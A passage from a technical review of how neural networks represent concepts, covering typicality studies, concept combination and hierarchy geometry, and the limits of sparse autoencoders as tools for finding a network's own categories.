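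They then sorted 962 everyday concepts into 23 categories using two rules. The prototype rule assigned each concept to the category with the nearest centroid, computed without that concept, and was right about 91% of the time. The exemplar rule assigned categories by nearest neighbour and was right 87% of the time. On an older set of category labels, the scores were 92% and 89%. With FastText word embeddings, the prototype rule scored 78%.

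A gap of three or four points is weak evidence for prototypes. Averages smooth out the noise in individual concepts, so they can be more accurate even if the network never computes an average. Both rules also came from the researchers, not the network. The test could not have favoured overlapping sets, because the researchers had removed every concept that belonged to more than one category.

Xu and colleagues' other results count against the idea that language models store only coarse categories. They used differences between activations to place concepts on 52 scales, such as animals by size or by danger, and the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82. They didn't test typicality, and they caution that models may not use these representations when generating ordinary text.

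### Asking the model

Earlier work mostly found modest agreement between models and human typicality ratings. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) cites an average correlation of 0.29 for word2vec across 16 categories. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found weak agreement using models' word predictions. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews that study and gives its correlations as 0.24 to 0.41, while typicality ratings that ChatGPT produced on request later reached 0.60 to 0.64. So a model's answers can reflect typicality that is hard to find in its embeddings.

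Pedrotti and colleagues' own study used narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs or drinking glasses, and treated the kinds that came to mind most readily as the most typical. For each category, they tested whether the sentence "X is a type of Y" was more predictable to a model when X was the most typical example than when it was the least typical. Guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73% for categories with up to five examples, 68% for those with six to ten and 61% for larger ones. It scored higher when the examples differed more in how readily they came to mind. But a sentence can also be predictable because its words are common, so word frequency may explain part of these results.

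When the models made their own lists, their top examples matched people's at most a quarter of the time. Broader categories can produce much stronger favourites. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. "Hammer" and "oak" each made up 95% of the answers in their categories, but the top reptile made up only 27%. The favourite wasn't simply the most frequent word. A shared favourite is a best example, but it doesn't show where the category ends.

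*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that all the models tested gave typical items higher output probabilities, but the models differed in how certain they were about those items. Encoder models trained to fill in missing words were more certain about typical items, as people are, while decoder models were less certain about them.

### Image models and an untrained control

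In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 520 adults saw one or three pictures with a made-up name and chose which other pictures the name fitted. In each of eight trained image models, Vera measured the distance from each picture to the centroid of the examples. People were less likely to extend the name to pictures further from the centroid. In one version of DINOv2, the odds of extending the name fell by about 96% with an extra standard deviation of distance.

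A network with random weights also showed the effect, with a cut of about two thirds, larger than in two of the trained models. Distance from a centroid can therefore predict human choices even when the network has learned no concepts. Studies of typicality in language models also need a random-weight control.

Distance also failed to explain a large shift in how people extended a name to new pictures. After seeing three pictures of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, people extended the name to only 1.1% of the pictures that shared just the broad category, such as other animals. After seeing three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%, although the average distances had changed only modestly. No single cut-off on distance reproduced the shift in any trained model, and distances to individual examples didn't capture it either. People seem to have chosen between a narrow category and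 a broad one, which is closer to choosing among overlapping sets than to grading membership by distance from a centre.

Training on language appears to bring image models' similarity ratings closer to people's. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) compared ratings for 30 categories of rock and found that models trained on both images and text matched people better than image classifiers did.

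### Changing the activations

Correlations can't show whether a network uses typicality. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, came closer to showing this by intervening. They told four models that a category had an invented property, such as that birds are "daxable", and asked whether other things had it too. Half the test items were members of the category, and some of the non-members were very similar to it. A bee, for example, is more similar to the bird category than a penguin is, according to a measure built from human judgements.

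The models usually said yes for members, even dissimilar ones, and no for non-members, though Llama 3 8B often said yes for similar non-members. Within both groups, more similar items got a higher probability of yes, so the answers seem to reflect both membership and degree of similarity.

The team then used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activation that carried "B is a kind of A", and copied that part from one prompt into another. Copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from no to yes. The swaps had the expected effect 80% to 85% of the time on a balanced test. When every member was dissimilar to its category and every non-member was similar to it, the figure fell to between 63% and 67%. With a different measure of similarity, it fell by only three to five percentage points.

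Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle membership with similarity, but the result may have a less interesting explanation. The score counts a swap as a success only if it produces the correct answer. If a model doesn't know that some unusual item is a bird, swapping in that item's activation will fail however cleanly the model stores membership. The experiment did not vary typicality while holding membership fixed.

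Even graded inferences wouldn't show that category membership is graded. In work by Steven Sloman that inspired the experiment, people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

### Odd numbers in activation space

Armstrong and colleagues' odd-number problem is worse for activations than for people's ratings. The activations for 7 and 447 are different points, so they will almost always differ in distance from any centroid and in cosine similarity to "odd number". So if these gradients match people's ratings, that is no more evidence that membership is graded for fruit than that it is graded for odd numbers.

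The same reasoning limits what the negative results show. If a model's gradient for birds doesn't match people's typicality ratings, the model may still have graded membership, with a different bird as the most typical member. Shani and colleagues' low correlations therefore don't support the crisp pictures, even when described as "categories without typicality".

Evidence that networks match people's disagreements doesn't show whether they store typicality, either. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that a scenario's position along directions inside language models predicted what share of people would call it possible. But that share, like the votes on whether chess is a sport, may reflect disagreement between people more than each person's doubt.

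### An experiment that would separate the three

An experimenter needs materials in which typicality, membership and confidence can be varied one at a time. Numbers allow this, and they also provide the control that the studies above lack.

| Quantity | Question for the model | Change that should affect it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | How good an example is it? | Replace one clear member with another: 7 with 447 |
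| Membership | Does it belong, yes or no? | Change the defining fact: 447 to 448 |
| Confidence | How likely is your answer to be right? | Supply the missing fact: 349,231 = 17 × 20,543, so it isn't prime |

The experimenter would take natural categories, such as fruit and furniture, from McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, which have separate data on membership and typicality. They would match typical and atypical members for word frequency and number of tokens, and repeat every measurement in a network with random weights.

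For each quantity, the experimenter averages the change in activation over many such pairs to get a steering direction, and keeps other pairs aside to test it. The experimenter then adds each direction to the activations in small steps, asking the model all three questions after every step. As a control, the experimenter also adds random directions of the same length, to measure how much any change of that size disturbs the answers.

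If membership is all or nothing, steering along the typicality direction should change the typicality ratings of both fruits and odd numbers but not the yes-or-no answers about membership. If membership depends on similarity, as in Hampton's threshold model, steering should also change the answers for borderline items such as tomatoes, but not for apples or 447. That effect should persist when the prompt supplies every relevant fact, and if it disappears, the steering was changing confidence.

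The answers should be examined one prompt at a time, because averaging many abrupt switches at slightly different points produces a smooth slope. Even a single switch will look slightly smooth, since the model outputs probabilities. The membership direction for odd numbers shows how smooth a sharp category looks under this method. If the probability of "yes" for tomato changes as steeply as it does for odd numbers, there is no sign of graded membership. If it stays at an intermediate value over a long stretch, even when the prompt supplies all the facts, the network is treating the tomato as a fruit to some degree.

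## How concepts combine and nest

People rarely use a concept on its own. Someone who has the concepts "pet" and "fish" can understand "pet fish" without being taught it, and someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they are animals. A model of concepts therefore has to handle conjunction, in which two concepts combine, and hierarchy, in which one concept contains another.

### The pet fish problem

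Osherson and Smith published the pet fish problem in 1981 as an objection to Zadeh's minimum rule for "and". If a guppy scores 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the rule gives it only 0.5 as a pet fish, but people rate it higher. Multiplying the grades gives 0.3, which is worse. Kamp and Partee's method doesn't help either, because the sharp boundaries that put the guppy in both categories can't outnumber those that put it in either one.

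A defender of fuzzy logic can reply that these scores measure typicality rather than membership. A guppy is fully a pet and fully a fish, so its membership grade is 1 in each category, and the minimum of the two grades is also 1.

However, Hampton found a similar pattern when he asked about membership itself. Given phrases such as "sports which are games", people often accepted items they had rejected as members of one of the two categories. Chess, for example, seems more acceptable as a sport which is a game than simply as a sport. It is a clear example of a game, and people seem to let that make up for its doubtful standing as a sport. This counts against treating concepts as sets, as well as against the minimum rule, because anything in the overlap of two sets must be in both.

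The pet fish problem refutes the minimum rule, but prototypes can survive it if "pet fish" has a prototype of its own. Under the membership function from the tomato example, $\exp(-\text{distance}/4)$, a guppy with grades of 0.5 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish is about 2.8 from the pet prototype and 2.0 from the fish prototype. If the guppy lies on the line between them and the pet fish prototype is at the midpoint, the guppy is only about 0.4 from the pet fish prototype and scores 0.91 as a pet fish.

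Averaging can't fully explain how concepts combine, since the midpoint between a typical pet and a typical fish might be half furry. Thagard (1984), in *Rules for Conceptual Combination*, proposed rules for choosing which elements of each concept to carry over. Some of these rules use only what the original concepts contain, but combinations can also lose and gain properties. Peeling an apple removes its redness, and a pet fish often lives in a bowl, unlike most pets and most fish. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) tests language models on such phrases and distinguishes properties that carry over, emerge or disappear.

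*Quantum Measurement, Entanglement and the Warping Mechanism of Human Perception* (2025) describes a more radical reply that replaces fuzzy grades with quantum probabilities. "Pet" and "fish" can then interfere as waves do, which can raise an item's score for "pet fish" above its scores for "pet" and "fish" separately. But researchers could fit almost any rating if they were free to adjust the interference term, so the theory has to predict the term's size in advance.

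### Adding vectors and intersecting sets

Networks often combine properties by adding vectors. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) explains when this works as "and" for word embeddings, which approximately record how much more often than chance a word appears near each context word $c$. Suppose "queen" combines the meanings "royal" and "woman", and these occur independently of each other, both in general and near $c$. Then

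$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid c)}{p(\text{queen})} = \log\frac{p(\text{royal}\mid c)}{p(\text{royal})} + \log\frac{p(\text{woman}\mid c)}{p(\text{woman})}$$

and the embeddings add up in the same way. Pets and fish are unlikely to be independent near the word "bowl", so the sum of their embeddings would miss some of the link between pet fish and bowls.

Addition can also differ from intersection when the properties are independent. In the food example, sweetness and savoury use have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 1). Along this combined direction, the tomato at (4, 6) and mango at (10, 0) both score 10. If "sweet and savoury" requires sweetness of at least 3 and savoury use of at least 5, the intersection includes the tomato but not mango. No threshold on the combined score can separate them, because mango's sweetness makes up for its lack of savouriness.

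Adding concept vectors resembles "and" because each vector can act as another requirement, and a longer list of requirements picks out fewer things. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) treats a summed vector as a list of its parts, but has to split two summed vectors back into parts to find what they share. A network could use both addition and intersection. It could represent a guppy as the sum of a "pet" part and a "fish" part, and later layers could apply a separate threshold to each part. If those layers used only the total, the network would overextend conjunctions, much as people do with chess.

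Researchers can also build intersection into the geometry. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) represents each concept as a flat subspace. "Man on a boat" and "is fishing" each span two directions, and the direction they share represents "man fishing on a boat". Ordinary language models don't have this constraint, and their representations of different properties interfere with one another. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compared 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, in Llama and Qwen models. Moving a word along one scale also changed the model's ratings of it on others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales.

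Context also shifts the representations of different words in somewhat different directions. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about 1,000 words into prompts that drew attention to properties such as their sensory qualities or the feelings they evoke. The shifts typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average shift, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. Adding one vector for each context is therefore a useful approximation, but it omits differences between words.

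Set intersection fails for some adjectives. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models correctly judge when an adjective still applies after the noun is replaced by a broader category. A red apple is a red fruit, as intersection predicts, but a small elephant isn't a small animal. "Small" has no single set of members because its threshold depends on the noun.

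### How a yes-or-no property becomes a vector

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed geometric theory of hierarchy. It covers the last step of a language model, which scores each token $y$ by multiplying the final activation by the token's vector, $g_y$. The theory starts from the requirement that adding a steering vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another, since otherwise it would partly be a vector for "dog" or "cat".

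Adding a vector $\ell$ to the activation changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by

$$\ell \cdot (g_{\text{dog}} - g_{\text{cat}}).$$

This has to be zero, so $\ell \cdot g_y$ must be the same for every animal word. By the same argument, it must also be the same for every word that isn't an animal. A suitable choice of origin makes the second value zero. If $\ell_w$ has length 1, this leaves

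$$\ell_w \cdot g_y = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \text{ has property } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $b_w$ is the gap between members and non-members. Park and colleagues give the property's direction this length, making it a vector they can meaningfully add and subtract. For instance, the vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal" gives the change that favours bird words over mammal words.

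In the exact form of this theory, concepts are sets, so a cat is as much an animal as a dog is. Any difference in typicality along the vector is an imperfection. Park and colleagues expect members to scatter slightly around $b_w$ in real models.

### Polytopes and right angles

A concept such as {mammal, bird, fish} has several values, each with its own vector. Park and colleagues represent the concept as the polytope with these vectors at its corners, in this case a triangle. They prove that the corners can't lie on one line if the values are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any combination of probabilities. Moving along a line couldn't make "fish" more likely without also changing the odds of "mammal" against "bird". In a triangle, moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side leaves those odds unchanged. Four such values form a tetrahedron, and so on.

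Adding the "animal" vector must leave the odds of "bird" against "mammal" alone, so it has to be perpendicular to the difference between those two vectors. It also has to be perpendicular to the difference between itself and either child. These vectors meet both conditions:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} = (2, 0, 0), \qquad \ell_{\text{bird}} = (2, 1, 0), \qquad \ell_{\text{mammal}} = (2, 0, 1)$$

Each child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent. Moving from mammal to bird changes only the last two coordinates, so the "animal" part stays the same. Because the mammal and bird vectors share that part, they are far from perpendicular to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.8.

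But angles depend on the choice of coordinates. If we stretch all the token vectors along one axis and shrink the activations to match, the angles change but the model's predictions don't. Park and colleagues used whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Without it, the right angles largely disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) likewise found no meaningful features in a hierarchical SAE trained on unwhitened token vectors.

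### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with broader categories above narrower ones. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and projected the vectors of the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0.

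This is good evidence that the categories have directions, but weaker evidence that their members are all equal. The estimation method favors directions along which members differ little, so it tends to leave out typicality. A plain average of the members gave more spread-out scores.

The team then calculated how adding a parent's vector would change the log odds between pairs of words. The table gives the average change and the standard deviation across pairs.

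| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Change in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The lower contrasts barely change on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2, the odds for an individual pair can easily change by a factor of three. The figures follow directly from the token vectors and don't depend on the text the model is reading, so they aren't separate evidence about its behaviour.

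### Right angles for nonsense categories

The difference between each child and its parent was almost perpendicular to the parent, as the theory predicts. But in high-dimensional spaces most vectors are almost perpendicular, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported the same geometry for nonsense categories and for untrained token vectors. It illustrated the problem with invented kinds: the tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the "blegg" vector is perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "blegg". (This works if the "blegg" vector is the average of its three tokens, but not if it is their sum, as in the post.)

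The same algebra holds for any list. Take $N$ perpendicular token vectors with squared length $d$. Average all of them to get the parent and any subset to get a child:

$$v_{\text{child}} \cdot v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{d}{N} = v_{\text{parent}} \cdot v_{\text{parent}}$$

Because the parent's word list contains the child's, the child vector minus the parent vector is perpendicular to the parent vector, even if the child's words are unrelated in meaning, such as "dog, sandwich, running".

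In reply, Park pointed to new controls. When the team paired child concepts with random parent concepts, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone don't explain them. Shuffled token vectors kept the right angles at first, as expected from the algebra. The team then estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's word list was no longer entirely contained in the parent's. After this change, only the unshuffled vectors kept their right angles.

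These controls address the objection about right angles but not the one about polytopes. Four random points in a high-dimensional space also form a tetrahedron, so finding one isn't informative. The theory predicts more specifically that the words of each category gather at its corner, but Park acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. The WordNet test also simplified the hierarchy by using only one parent for categories that have several.

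### Hierarchies in earlier layers

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined earlier layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they fitted a linear map from an item to its parent, such as from Osaka to Japan, and inverted it to get a direction for each parent. They tested these directions on branches they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested the directions on Asia and Africa.

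In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent for 52% to 93% of items, depending on the domain. Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the new parent the more likely answer in 35% to 67% of cases. Performance peaked when the maps used 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand.

Using the centroid (average) of a parent concept's children as the parent's direction lowered accuracy for organisms from 72% to 44% and the success rate of interventions from 57% to 18%. This counts against the simplest prototype account, although the experiment tested centroids as directions, not as locations.

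Maps from one domain could often identify parents in another, but interventions using them mostly failed. Predictions at different levels were also sometimes inconsistent. For Leping, a city in China, the predicted country was India but the predicted region was Eastern Asia. Nested sets would rule this out, but the team fitted each level separately, so the inconsistency may come from the maps rather than the model.

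### What word co-occurrence explains

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived the geometry from the tendency of words with related meanings to appear near each other, without assuming any mechanism for hierarchies. For words that name organisms, their measure of this tendency falls by about 70% with each extra step between two words in WordNet.

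For the words bird, fish, flower and tree, let $a$ be the pairwise measure for a word with itself, $s$ for siblings such as bird and fish, and $c$ for cousins such as bird and tree, with $a > s > c > 0$. In embeddings built from these numbers, the variance is $a + s - 2c$ along the contrast between animals and plants and $a - s$ along the contrast between bird and fish. The first is larger by $2(s - c)$. Broad divisions therefore stand out more than fine ones, even though the embeddings contain only pairwise statistics.

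Nava and Wyart found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's token vectors. They also ran Park and colleagues' test on artificial embeddings built only from the co-occurrence formula, and again found nearly right angles between parents and refinements. So the right angles aren't evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The theory doesn't yet cover how transformers learn, and it leaves out ambiguous words. Co-occurrence also may not explain everything about how models arrange concepts, since Hu and colleagues found that it couldn't fully account for the similarities between different models' arrangements.

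### Does the network use the hierarchy?

Even if a network learned an arrangement of concepts from word statistics, it may still rely on that arrangement. In the last layer, the arrangement certainly affects which words the model outputs. But making all animal words more likely is different from inferring that a robin breathes because it is an animal. Sakata and colleagues' interventions changed which parent category a model named, but they didn't show that the model draws conclusions from that category.

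Rodriguez and colleagues came closer to showing that models reason with the hierarchy. Their interventions changed whether models extended an invented property to a category's members, but similarity also influenced the results. A stricter experiment would edit the direction that represents the robin's parent category, changing it from "bird" to "fish", and then ask whether robins have gills without naming either category. If the model's answers about gills, feathers and eggs change along with its answer to "what kind of thing is a robin?", it is using the hierarchy to reason, but if only that last answer changes, the direction just controls a label.

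### Where each picture fails

A single crisp partition can't represent combined or nested concepts because it puts each item in only one cell. A guppy can't be in both a pet cell and a fish cell, and a robin can't be in separate cells for robins, birds and animals. A series of increasingly fine partitions can represent a tree of nested concepts, but it would have to place the guppy under either pets or fish. Separate partitions for "pet or not" and "fish or not" avoid this problem, but they amount to overlapping sets.

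Continuous surfaces can combine independent properties by addition, as in the Minkowski hypothesis. They can also represent some hierarchies, since a range of dates can contain a shorter range. But "robin", "bird" and "animal" aren't obviously ranges of a single variable.

Graded prototypes can explain why a guppy is such a good example of a pet fish, but only with an extra rule for building new prototypes. They handle hierarchy poorly because closeness doesn't carry over from one level to the next. A robin can be close to the bird prototype, and birds close to the animal prototype, without the robin being close enough to count as an animal. Hampton found that people do sometimes reason this way, calling car seats chairs and chairs furniture but denying that car seats are furniture.

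Overlapping sets handle hierarchy best, because if all robins are birds and all birds are animals, all robins must be animals. They also give the right members for "pet fish", but they can't explain why a guppy is a typical pet fish, or people's judgements about chess and car seats. A network trained on human writing might have learned the same inconsistencies. SAE features rarely nested as human categories do, which could be a sign of this or could reflect how the dictionary divides the network's activations.

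## Do sparse dictionaries find the network's own boundaries?

Much of the evidence for overlapping sets, like the evidence for nesting, may reflect the SAE rather than the network. An SAE tests for each feature separately and lets several be active at once, so its features will overlap whatever the network does. Overlap alone is therefore not evidence that the network uses overlapping sets. The positions of the features' borders might be evidence, but only if they come from the network and not from the SAE's design.

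### How an encoder limits a feature's shape

An SAE encoder first computes a score for every feature, $v_i = e_i \cdot h + b_i$, and then adjusts the list of scores so that most of them are zero. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that the adjustment in common designs is built from projections. A projection moves the list $v$ to the nearest point in a fixed set $S$:

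$$\Pi_S(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|^2$$

In a ReLU SAE, $S$ contains every list with no negative numbers, so the scores (3, 2, −1) become (3, 2, 0). In a Top-K SAE, each list in $S$ must also have at most $k$ numbers above zero, so with $k = 1$ the same scores become (3, 0, 0). A JumpReLU SAE keeps a score if it passes a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Expressing this rule requires a sum of two projections.

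The activation function determines which regions of activation space a feature can cover. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active when its own score is high enough, whatever the other scores are, so its region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat border. A Top-K feature is active only when its score is among the k highest. Without offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so each region consists of wedges that start at the origin and widen forever. In higher dimensions, these wedges are called hyperpyramids.

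A feature can match a concept exactly only if a region of the shape its design allows can contain all the concept's members and nothing else. Each design therefore depends on an assumption about how the network arranges its concepts. The table includes Hindupur and colleagues' own design, SpaDE.

| Design | Region where a feature is active | Assumption about concepts | Copes without flat borders between concepts? | Copes with concepts of different dimensions? |
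|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | A flat border separates each one from the rest | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat border separates each one from the rest | No | Yes |
| Top-K | Union of hyperpyramids | Angles separate them, and all have the same number of dimensions | Partly | No |
| SpaDE | Union of convex polytopes near a prototype | Distances separate them | Yes | Yes |

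### Concepts that break the assumptions

To test the flat-border assumption, the team placed six round clusters on a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. The three far clusters form a triangle around the near ones, so any half-space that contains the centre of a near cluster also contains the centre of a far one. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on far clusters but never scored above 0.5 on near ones. Top-K features scored moderately on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

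A second test used five clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A Top-K SAE uses the same number of features, $k$, for every input. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more features for higher-dimensional clusters.

The first failure is easy to produce in two dimensions, but flat borders are much less restrictive in thousands of dimensions, so the results from trained networks matter more. In a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE had features that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, SpaDE features perfectly matched a few of ten image classes, including tench and French horn. DINOv2's training involved comparisons with prototypes, which may have favoured SpaDE, but the grammar model's training did not.

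### Distances instead of directions

SpaDE (short for sparsemax distance encoder) replaces the usual scores with squared distances to learned prototypes $p_i$:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|h - p_i\|^2$$

Sparsemax maps its input to the nearest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Many of these numbers can be exactly zero, unlike attention weights. The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly a prototype's weight falls to zero as its distance grows.

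With the fruit prototype at (8, 2), the vegetable prototype at (2, 8) and $\lambda = 1/72$, the tomato at (4, 6) gets a weight of one third for fruit and two thirds for vegetable. Plain water at (0, 1) gets 0.42 and 0.58, although it is far from both prototypes, because the weights have to add up to 1. If we move the tomato to the fruit prototype, its fruit weight rises to 1, and it stays at 1 if we continue to (10, 0). With a graded prototype, the weight would peak at the prototype and decline beyond it, but here it declines only if another prototype lies further out. SpaDE's weights are shares of a fixed total, like a mixture model's responsibilities, and not independent degrees of membership.

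SpaDE's high scores are also limited evidence because Hindupur and colleagues tested only concepts that exclude one another, which suit features that compete for a fixed total. Two SpaDE features can't both have a weight of 1, even when an image is fully red and fully round. The results are good evidence that a dictionary's design affects which concepts it finds, but much weaker evidence that networks use distances, since distances are built into SpaDE just as flat borders are built into ReLU.

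### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also miss a concept that fits its assumptions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs represent a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", took the activation at "dog", and compared a linear probe with features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. No SAE feature matched the probe's average performance.

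One reason was feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. For the letter L, one SAE had a feature for capitals and another for lower case. The team counted a split whenever adding another feature to a small classifier raised its F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting is fairly harmless because the narrow features together still cover the concept.

Absorption is harder to notice. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", a word the probe classified correctly. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had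 no significant effect when the team first removed the probe's direction from the feature.

Absorption follows from the penalty on activity. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

The activation for "short" is $f_1 + f_2$. The first feature's activity is $1 - \delta$ and the second's is 1, so the SAE rebuilds

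$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The result is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activity is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. In the team's toy example, the broad property occurred in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. Full absorption cuts the average activity of the two features from 0.30 to 0.25.

When the strength of the broad property varied, the toy SAE absorbed it only partly. The broad feature's activity was 1 when its property occurred alone, but 0.22 when the narrow property was also present. With both present, the activity fell to 0.12 when the broad property weakened to 0.9, and to zero when it weakened to 0.75. If a real SAE did this with "short", someone who read activity as degree of membership would conclude that the word only marginally begins with S. SAEs can therefore produce graded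 values for a concept that is all or nothing.

The team defined the absorption rate as the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly. A token counted as an absorption only if every feature for its letter was inactive and one other feature, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the answer than any other feature. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more features or fewer active at once. The rate probably understates how common absorption is, because it excludes cases where several features together replace the letter's main feature or where that main feature is weakly active.

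Absorption also prevents nesting. Once "short" stops activating the "starts with S" feature, the narrow category lies outside the broad one. But absorption can explain only some of the failures Zhang and colleagues found, because in the most common one, both concepts had the same feature or nearly identical ones.

### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

If SAEs found a network's own categories, a larger SAE should add missing ones and keep the rest. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. In GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half its size. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so these features, including one that responded to "make sure", contained information it had missed. The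 larger SAE's other features mostly repeated information the smaller one already had, sometimes by splitting a feature and sometimes by combining several.

The team then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, to see whether those directions were made of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This supports Smith's worry that large dictionaries store combinations. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

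These results are compatible with the stability that Peng and colleagues found across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and use the additional ones for combinations.

Random starting values also affect which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in these values. They paired up the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs than for Top-K ones, and it rose with longer training and fell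 with larger dictionaries.

Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an SAE can find a sensible category that another run divides differently or misses.

The disagreement may matter less than one would expect from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare details of wording and have little effect individually. In artificial data, different runs found the same low-dimensional subspace but different directions within it. SAEs that tile a curved surface in different places could disagree in a similar way.

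### Dictionaries with random parts

A clear description doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network learned, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues. An untrained transformer still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can have a feature for the word "short" even if the network has learned nothing about language.

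In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder move only a limited distance from its random starting values, and trained everything else. These baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on standard tests.

| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
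|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

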